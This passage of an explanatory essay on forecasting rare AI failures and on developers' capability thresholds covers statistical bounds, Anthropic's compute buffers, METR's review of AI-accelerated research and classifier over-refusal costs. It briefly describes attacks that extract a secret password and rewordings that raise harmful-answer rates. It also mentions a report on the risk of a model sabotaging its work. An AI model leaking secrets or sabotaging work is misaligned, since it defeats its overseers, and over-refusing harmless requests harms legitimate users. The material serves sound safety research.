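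Being too low half the time is a sensible target for comparing forecasting methods, but using it in a safety case would mean treating a needless delay as just as bad as an unexpected harm of the same size. By the formula in the first section, a forecast that is too low 34% of the time is at about the 66th percentile, and using it means treating an underestimate as roughly twice as bad as an overestimate. The hypothetical developer who bore the whole burden of caution and a tenth of the harm chose the same percentile.

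The method used by Jones and colleagues errs towards caution unintentionally. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this to how the method assigns a rarity to each of the top ten scores. On average, the highest score in a test is rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line predicts too rapid a rise. How much the method overestimates depends on the number of scores used, how far it extrapolates and the shape of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that the overestimate is not a reliable margin, and that a developer who wants a margin should add one to an accurate forecast or use a confidence bound.

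In Jones and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, 17% of the forecasts from 100 test prompts to 90,000 system prompts were too low. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error fell by about 40%, but the share of forecasts that were too low rose to 28%. A more careful developer who ran the larger test would thus have had a more accurate forecast but a greater chance of an underestimate. A proper 95% upper bound would be too low about 5% of the time with either test, and the larger test would bring the bound closer to the true value.

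### Turning the forecast into an upper bound

Even a developer who knew the line exactly would need to allow for chance. Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, so a deployment of n queries has about a 63% chance of containing at least one query that scores above it. For the forecast to be too low only 5% of the time, the developer would have to read the line at about 20 times the planned number of queries. In the example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 8.8%.

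In practice the line is fitted to ten scores, and uncertainty about its slope matters more. Suppose the tail is straight and the tenth-highest score is exactly at the one-in-100 level. The other nine scores provide nine independent measurements of how quickly the tail rises. With so few, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 1.9 times the fitted value. Using that limit raises the forecast for 100,000 queries to 26%.

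| Forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.7% |
| Allowing for luck, with the line known exactly | 8.8% |
| Allowing for uncertainty in the slope | 26% |
| Both allowances at full strength | 61% |

The last row is more cautious than a 95% bound because it compounds two cautious assumptions, just as the cancer estimates overshot by multiplying several cautious factors. Combining the two uncertainties properly would give a figure between 26% and 61%.

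If the developer had tested 10,000 queries and fitted the same line, the best estimate would still be 1.7%, but the upper limit that accounts for uncertainty in the slope would fall from 26% to 14%. A regulator that accepted an upper limit of at most 20% would approve the developer after the larger test but require more testing after the smaller one. If the regulator used the best estimate instead, the developer would pass with either test, and users and the public would bear the extra uncertainty of the smaller one.

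Jones and colleagues would like to see uncertainty estimates, among other improvements. But a confidence limit of this kind would still depend on the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the test and that real queries resemble the test queries.

### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user messages instead of queries written by an AI model. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For one set of messages, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

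The messages had been split at random, so the test and deployment sets did not differ systematically. One possible cause of the extrapolation error is a tail that rises faster than a straight line. Another is a rare kind of query that a small test is likely to miss. Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment around the second cause, in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 almost always contained at least one. When a test contains no attacks, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, so no calculation on those scores would reveal that the attacks exist.

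The proposed remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made the worst leaks far less likely. The training needs a safeguard, because in one run without it the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The largest model trained in the study had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model.

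Harmless rewording can also change the risk greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate small probabilities of eliciting a harmful answer by altering a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it. They collect harmful answers from that version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give some harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. They can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would by repeatedly sampling the original model.

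Angell and colleagues then had another AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully. The worst rewording raised that chance to 19%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have badly misjudged how often users could get a harmful answer.

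They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This was easier than forecasting a real deployment, because the random split put rewordings of the same requests on both sides. They also worked from the measured probabilities without extending a line, so the method cannot predict a worst case higher than any in the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, another 2026 paper, similarly suggests using better estimates of individual probabilities in the method of Jones and colleagues. That would remove the need for a fixed harmful sentence, which misses every other way of wording the same instructions, but it would not help with kinds of query missing from the test.

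Angell and colleagues need access to a model's internal workings, which outside auditors of commercial models usually lack. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst replies, search for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. Suppose they keep the worst tenth three times, and 30% of the final group exceeds their threshold for a bad reply. The estimated probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They used this method to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. Because the random prompts are strings of word fragments, unlike anything most people would type, Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are suitable for comparing models but do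 not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

### When users change

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and say that they did not study what happens when the sources differ. People who want harmful answers will change their queries after refusals, and ordinary users will try new things with a more capable model. A confidence limit calculated from the test cannot account for these changes because the test contains no information about queries that nobody has sent yet.

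Checking that the test queries look similar to real ones is not enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. When they drew the test prompts in the password experiment from only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

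Measuring how much extrapolation error matters requires comparing forecasts with real deployments. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with forecasts made by replaying old conversations with new models. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, and the largest errors came mostly from the replay setup, not from changes in what users asked. This is encouraging for common kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts did well when a behaviour became much more or less common after a release, but over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they had no clear advantage over assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model.

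A developer could use such a record to set a margin, for example by multiplying each forecast by the error factor that 95% of past forecasts stayed within. But the record would have to cover the same kind of failure, and OpenAI does not expect replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. Developers have little choice but to extrapolate for rarer failures, and no one has yet checked those extrapolations against a real deployment of billions of messages.

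Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that a developer can update the forecast as users change. As with giving a drug to one volunteer first, this helps only if the warning comes before serious harm. Early users also bear more of the risk than they would if the developer could forecast accurately before release.

### What testing alone can show

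Aviation engineers faced a similar problem when they wanted software in aircraft controls to have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Software that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

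Like Jones and colleagues, some software engineers hoped to extrapolate instead. They tested a program until it failed, fixed the bug, tested again, and fitted a line to the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after researchers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the line and found that the program would meet the aviation target once 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the last of them alone would take about 340,000 years. Their calculation assumed that the line held perfectly over more than 11 further orders of magnitude, while Jones and colleagues tested their extrapolation over at most three.

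In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to work out how much confidence a failure-free test can support. If someone starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and sees it run for some time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. The same holds for queries. If all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, 1,000 queries without a failure give a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be free of failures and a 0.1% chance that the next million will be. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on something other than the test.

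AI developers have two advantages over the engineers of 1993. They can measure near misses, as Jones and colleagues do, and they can run thousands of copies of a model cheaply. By the rule of three, about three billion queries without a failure would support a claim that failures are rarer than one in a billion. People already send language models billions of queries a day, so the number of tests may no longer be the main obstacle for a large developer. The developer would still need test queries that resembled future ones and a grading method that almost never missed a failure.

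### Dealing with the doubt that remains

Since tests cannot settle the question, a safety case has to rest partly on argument, and the argument may be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates the risk stated in a claim from the confidence in the argument for it. A developer might claim that the chance of serious harm is below some figure and be 95% confident in the reasoning. A claim of lower risk is usually harder to support, so confidence in it may be lower.

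Researchers tried to quantify their confidence in a small part of a safety case arguing that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and its claim held only if all seven did. To be 95% confident in the claim, a reader had to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The researchers doubt that anyone could reach that level for judgements about future events, and a full safety case would have many more components. Confidence might be easier to build if several independent arguments supported the same claim, because one could fail without undermining the others. They still recommend the exercise because looking for doubts improves the case even when the final number is not credible.

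Conservative Bayesian inference turns such doubts into a cautious figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires an assessor to say, before seeing the tests, how likely every possible failure rate is, and few people could do that honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one statement, such as "I am 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000." It then assumes the worst set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

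Before any testing, the worst possibility is that the system fails at exactly 1 in 100,000 if the assessor is right and every time if the assessor is wrong. The expected failure rate is then

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05001,

or about 50,000 failures per million uses. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt, so a much stronger claim made with the same confidence would hardly change the result.

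Suppose the system then passes 1,000 trials. A system that always failed could not have done so, and one that failed extremely rarely would do little harm. The worst remaining case is a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is high enough to matter, yet a system with that rate would still pass all 1,000 trials more than a third of the time. If the 5% doubt is assigned to that rate, the expected failure rate falls to 29 per million.

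| Clean trials | Highest expected failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50,010 |
| 100 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 12 |

The clean trials alone gave a 95% upper bound of 2,990 failures per million after 1,000 trials. The figure of 29 per million is lower because it also uses the assessor's 95% confidence, and because it is an expected value under pessimistic beliefs, not an upper bound on the true rate. However many trials the system passes, this figure never falls below 10 per million, the rate in the assessor's original statement. The result therefore depends heavily on who is allowed to make that statement. If a developer's staff were 95% confident and an outside reviewer only 50% confident, the reviewer's figure before testing would be ten times as high.

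The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the assessor's 5% doubt is about that assumption, because users may behave in ways the testers never tried, trials without failures don't reduce it. The worst case then stays at about 50,000 failures per million, however many trials the developer runs.

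## Compute buffers before dangerous capability thresholds

An AI model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon may have a successor that can, and the developer needs to know this before anyone can misuse or steal the successor. Several frontier developers have therefore defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. They try to trigger a warning at some margin below each threshold.

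Anthropic (2023) set a numerical compute buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. The company dropped the number a year later, and its current policy relies much more on its executives' judgement.

### Fourfold steps and a sixfold buffer

The 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that Anthropic took as early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model outgrew the company's security measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause.

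Staff could not test a model continuously, because a serious test could take a long time and would probably require fine-tuning the model first. Anthropic therefore spaced its tests by effective compute, which is roughly the computation needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. If a developer doubles the computation and finds a method that makes each unit twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from measures such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

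The policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic aimed to design them to trigger at a sixth of the level at which the danger would begin. Suppose the danger begins at 100 units. The tests then trigger at 16.7 units. A model just under 16.7 passes, and its next test comes at

4 × 16.7 = 66.7 units,

which is two thirds of the threshold. From there, a further increase of only 1.5-fold (6/4) would reach it.

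Anthropic chose a buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely while staff ran the tests. The tests therefore use up part of the factor of 1.5. If a training run took 60 days to reach 66.7 units and continued at the same rate, it would reach 100 units 30 days later, so tests that took longer than 30 days would finish too late.

This is the worst case. If a model is equally likely to pass the trigger at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale, half of all models will be at less than twice the trigger level at the next test. With a sixfold buffer, that is 33 units or less. More seriously, the buffer may not be sixfold. Nobody has yet built a model at the threshold, so the testers have to guess how far below it their test triggers.

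| True size of the buffer | Level at the next test, median case | Level at the next test, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 20% of the threshold | 40% |
| 6-fold | 33% | 67% |
| 4-fold | 50% | 100% |
| 3-fold | 67% | 133% |
| 2-fold | 100% | 200% |

If the testers overestimate the buffer by a factor of two, a model can be a third past the threshold before anyone tests it again. More frequent tests would help, since the worst case falls in proportion to the interval between tests, but they would not reveal that the buffer was too small.

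### Gains that need almost no training compute

Developers can also make a finished model more capable without training a new one, for example by giving it a web browser or having it write out its reasoning. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such post-training enhancements and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Most matched the gain from a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched the gain from a more than 20-fold increase. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

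If a model at 66.7 units gains a fivefold enhancement that the testers had not applied, it becomes equivalent to a model at 333 units, more than three times the threshold. The same enhancement would take a model that had just passed its test at 16.7 units to 83, which is below the threshold, but a 20-fold enhancement would take it to 333. The full buffer is therefore large enough to cover a typical enhancement from the survey, but the 1.5-fold margin left in the worst case is not.

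This comparison is somewhat unfair to the policy. Anthropic defined level 3 to include anything a model could do with the best known enhancements costing less than 1% as much as its training, so a good test would already have counted their effects. Only new enhancements, or ones the testers failed to apply, would use up the buffer. The policy also required separate tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a gain on a mathematics benchmark may not carry over to making weapons.

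But testers do miss known enhancements. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including prompting the model to reason step by step and choosing the best of several answers, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Both techniques belong to types of enhancement in the 2023 survey. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

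The most important enhancement since then has been training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. This result is about the speed of progress and doesn't convert directly into a compute multiple, but it does show that a change made mostly after the initial training can shift the whole trend. A buffer based on the previous trend would not account for that shift.

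A quarterly check finds such a gain after it has arrived. That may be soon enough for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict it. If someone has already stolen the model, the developer can't stop the thief from using the gain, so the public bears the risk.

### Reviewing the alarms but not the silences

Anthropic acknowledged in the 2023 policy that it was not yet possible to "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". The sixfold buffer was therefore more like a toxicologist's safety factor than a confidence limit, and no calculation supported its size.

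If a test triggered before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It might conclude that the test was overly conservative, having triggered more than sixfold below the threshold, and that the model was not close to being dangerous. Staff would then write new tests, update the policy with the board's approval, and resume training.

Some rule of this kind is necessary, because a company that could never correct an oversensitive test would have a strong reason to write insensitive ones. However, an alarm automatically led to a review of whether the test was too strict, with no matching review for leniency after a pass. Suppose a test gives false alarms for 10% of safe models and misses 10% of dangerous ones. A review that corrects four out of five false alarms reduces them to 2% but leaves the misses at 10%. If Anthropic learned some other way that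 a released model could set off the alarm after all, under the policy it would stop supplying the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones.

The same company ran the tests, judged whether they had been too cautious and paid for any pause. Regulators also let chemical companies replace a default factor with data, but the regulator decides whether the data are good enough.

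### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024. The new version kept the fourfold interval but called for checking post-training gains every six months instead of every three. Anthropic explained that the shorter schedule had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic had also missed the three-month deadline once, by three days.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, writing that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. According to the company's log, the tests in one domain had never been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered this a minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly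 with scale among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models.

Food regulators similarly lacked evidence for the factor of 100, but they kept it and added further factors where the data were weak. Anthropic instead required its staff to argue that each model was far enough from every threshold. If staff could not show this, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May of that year required the company to act as though the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic used that rule the same month, when it applied stronger safeguards to a model without proof that the model was dangerous.

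The new default was stricter than the old rule in one respect, because inconclusive evidence now counted against the model. But it removed the only figure that an outsider could compare with a result. Critics complained that the chief executive, who had strong reasons to release models, would decide what "far enough" meant. Defenders replied that executives could only accept or reject a case that staff had already made, and that the 2023 policy had not fixed most of its tests in advance either. Both points seem right. The sixfold buffer had constrained the company less than it appeared to, and the company responded by removing it instead of enlarging it.

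The six-month schedule also protects less as progress speeds up. Anthropic measured post-training gains in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate them. To illustrate a normal pace, the company's current policy uses a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute, from three times the computation and three times the efficiency. Effective compute triples in six months at that pace, but at double the pace it grows ninefold, which exceeds the entire old buffer. The fourfold rule should trigger a test before growth reaches that level, provided that the measure of effective compute captures the gains.

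### Competitors and the end of unilateral commitments

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below the thresholds. Its staff judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate a junior researcher's work, but the company said ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although the policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

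Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer commits the company to keeping its own models' risk at an acceptable level whatever its rivals do. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

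The formula from the first section shows how much this argument reduces a developer's caution. Suppose an underestimate of risk is 19 times as bad for the world as an overestimate, which justifies a 95% upper bound. A developer who believes that rivals would cause four fifths of the same harm anyway will count only the remaining fifth. Its ratio falls from 19 to 3.8, so it will choose roughly the 79th percentile (3.8/4.8 ≈ 0.79). If five developers all reason like this, all five will choose the 79th percentile, although the ratio for the public is still 19 to 1. Each may be right about its rivals, but the public still gets less protection than that ratio justifies.

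Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge every frontier developer's safety arguments. Until then, it has made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads the field with a model that can dramatically accelerate research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match them or delay. It does not promise to delay when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, the situation it gave as its reason for the change. A later revision of the policy adds that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances.

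Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the risks of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies would pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

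Weighing benefits against risks makes explicit what is lost by being cautious, which a compute buffer does not. But the people doing the weighing work for the company that earns the revenue from a release, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. The reports have at least made more of the reasoning public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of them but came to think Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept private.

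### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind started with a similar system. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It promised an adequate safety buffer but didn't specify the size. With a sixfold interval between tests, the buffer would have had to exceed sixfold to leave any margin in the worst case.

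In 2025 DeepMind replaced the fixed intervals with regular testing and an "alert threshold" for each early-warning test. A model that passes the alert threshold might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. DeepMind can test more often or adjust the threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. This sizes the buffer to cover the progress a developer could make between tests, so in principle, unlike a fixed sixfold buffer, it adapts when progress speeds up. But it works only if DeepMind can forecast that progress, and outsiders have no number to check.

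Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level but that a revised version might within the next few months. It said it had sped up its work on safeguards, but it did not withhold the model.

### Progress "observed or expected"

Anthropic has a threshold for AI-accelerated research because it worries that if AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, all the other dangerous capabilities could arrive very quickly. Under version 3.4, it considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice both the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and the rate it would otherwise expect. For this second test, automation must plausibly be a substantial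 cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In the company's example, effective compute that had grown ninefold a year would have to grow 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.

The word "expects" makes this an early-warning threshold, since the company can cross it before any measurement shows the acceleration. The policy does not specify how far ahead the company must look or how confident it must be.

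METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that the report's argument left out how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

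In its public report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company expressed more doubt in the unredacted version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower, but it considered it plausible that the speed-up was already more than twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

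METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was accurate as a best estimate but left out that an upper bound would have been above the threshold.

METR published its own estimate in November, after spending 11 weeks at the company. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the numbers behind this:

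| Measure of acceleration | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's combined benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range METR would not find surprising, all evidence considered | about 1.3 to 3 |

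The benchmark index alone gives a best estimate below the threshold of two and an upper bound well above it. If we treat the confidence interval as a probability distribution, which is a simplification, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is between about 37% and 56%, depending on how we account for the interval's asymmetry. If that chance is 40%, declaring the threshold crossed is the better choice if missing a real crossing is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

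A false alarm would be a fairly small burden under the current policy. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything, unless one of its promises about competitors applies. The company plans to respond with ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, more systematic checks of its models' behaviour and outside review of its Risk Reports. Most of these would be useful even if the true acceleration were 1.7. That is a good reason to use an upper bound here, though the case would be weaker if crossing the threshold meant an automatic pause.

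The interval leaves out most of the model error. The benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the result may not apply to messier real work. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

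Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, compared METR's public findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

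### A waiting period

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of buffer. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the pause is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and that Anthropic also said it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

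At 81-fold growth per year, effective compute increases by about 18% in 14 days and roughly doubles in 60 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise far too small and supposes six more generations of models might be enough to reach extreme capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

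Waiting voluntarily sets a developer back, and sets it back further if competitors do not wait too. That helps explain why Amodei proposes a longer period for everyone than Anthropic has adopted for itself. The value of the wait depends on whether staff use the time for tests that could change their decision.

### Checking an extrapolation from private data

Outsiders can measure some of this progress, but they see only the models that companies release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and otherwise no change in pace. The case for a sustained acceleration is much stronger when the data include the company's unreleased models. Tests of public models are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),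 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

METR saw far more than the public, including internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and forecasts, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid accelerating other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose which important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

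Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If the redacted material shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk that the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Nor can they judge whether they would reach METR's conclusion from the redacted evidence, much of which METR says has several plausible interpretations.

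The terms of outside review have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that October review, which covered a different part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Version 3.4 requires a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires. They may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it therefore accepted more scrutiny of its next heavily redacted report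 than it had to accept in August.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier urged Anthropic to publish its modelling of the acceleration or let third parties review it privately. Mowshowitz goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence. Drug and pesticide regulators routinely read trade secrets that the public never sees, and they can refuse approval if the evidence does not persuade them. METR can publish its disagreement, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide what happens next.

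## Treating an AI model as dangerous until shown otherwise

In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as past a capability threshold because staff could not show otherwise. This was the default that had replaced the company's numerical buffer. In July, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent. Neither company had established that its model was dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4

A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical education to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would then need the safeguards of Anthropic's safety level 3 (ASL-3).

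In the most informative test, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet-only group an average score of 25%. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if a model multiplied that score by no more than 2.8, and would rise significantly if the multiple was five or more.

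Opus 4 multiplied the score by 2.53, so the best estimate was on the acceptable side. Anthropic decided that this was too close to rule the danger out. A rough calculation supports that decision. Anthropic reported the averages with margins of 11 to 13 percentage points. If those are standard deviations among nine people per group, the upper bounds are as follows:

| Model used | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score | 95% upper bound on the multiple |
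|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 3.4 |

If the margins are 95% confidence intervals instead, the upper bounds rise to just under 2.8 for Sonnet 4 and about 4.0 for Opus 4. On either reading, a rule based on upper bounds would have separated the two models as Anthropic did when it released Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but under its ordinary safeguards.

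These bounds cover only sampling error. The larger uncertainty was whether someone who writes a better plan is also more likely to succeed in a laboratory. The research group Active Site tested laboratory success more directly in a randomised trial from June to August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted tasks relevant to working with viruses. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core tasks (roughly four people), compared with about 7% of those with only the internet (roughly five). Pooling the individual tasks gave a best estimate that the models multiplied success by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

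The trial provides some evidence that the default was overcautious for that generation of models, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. In February 2026 Anthropic called the laboratory evidence ambiguous. It also complained that more capable models are available by the time such studies finish.

Treating a model as dangerous by default meant more refusals for users and higher computing costs for the company. An early version of Anthropic's filter for dangerous requests refused an extra 3,800 requests per million in ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by about 24%. The extra refusals would be a small burden if spread across all users, but if one request in 100 concerned biology or chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on those, 38% of them would be refused. Anthropic reduced these burdens considerably once it had a reason to. By January 2026 it had a version that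 wrongly refused about 500 harmless requests per million and added about 1% to computing costs.

### ChatGPT agent

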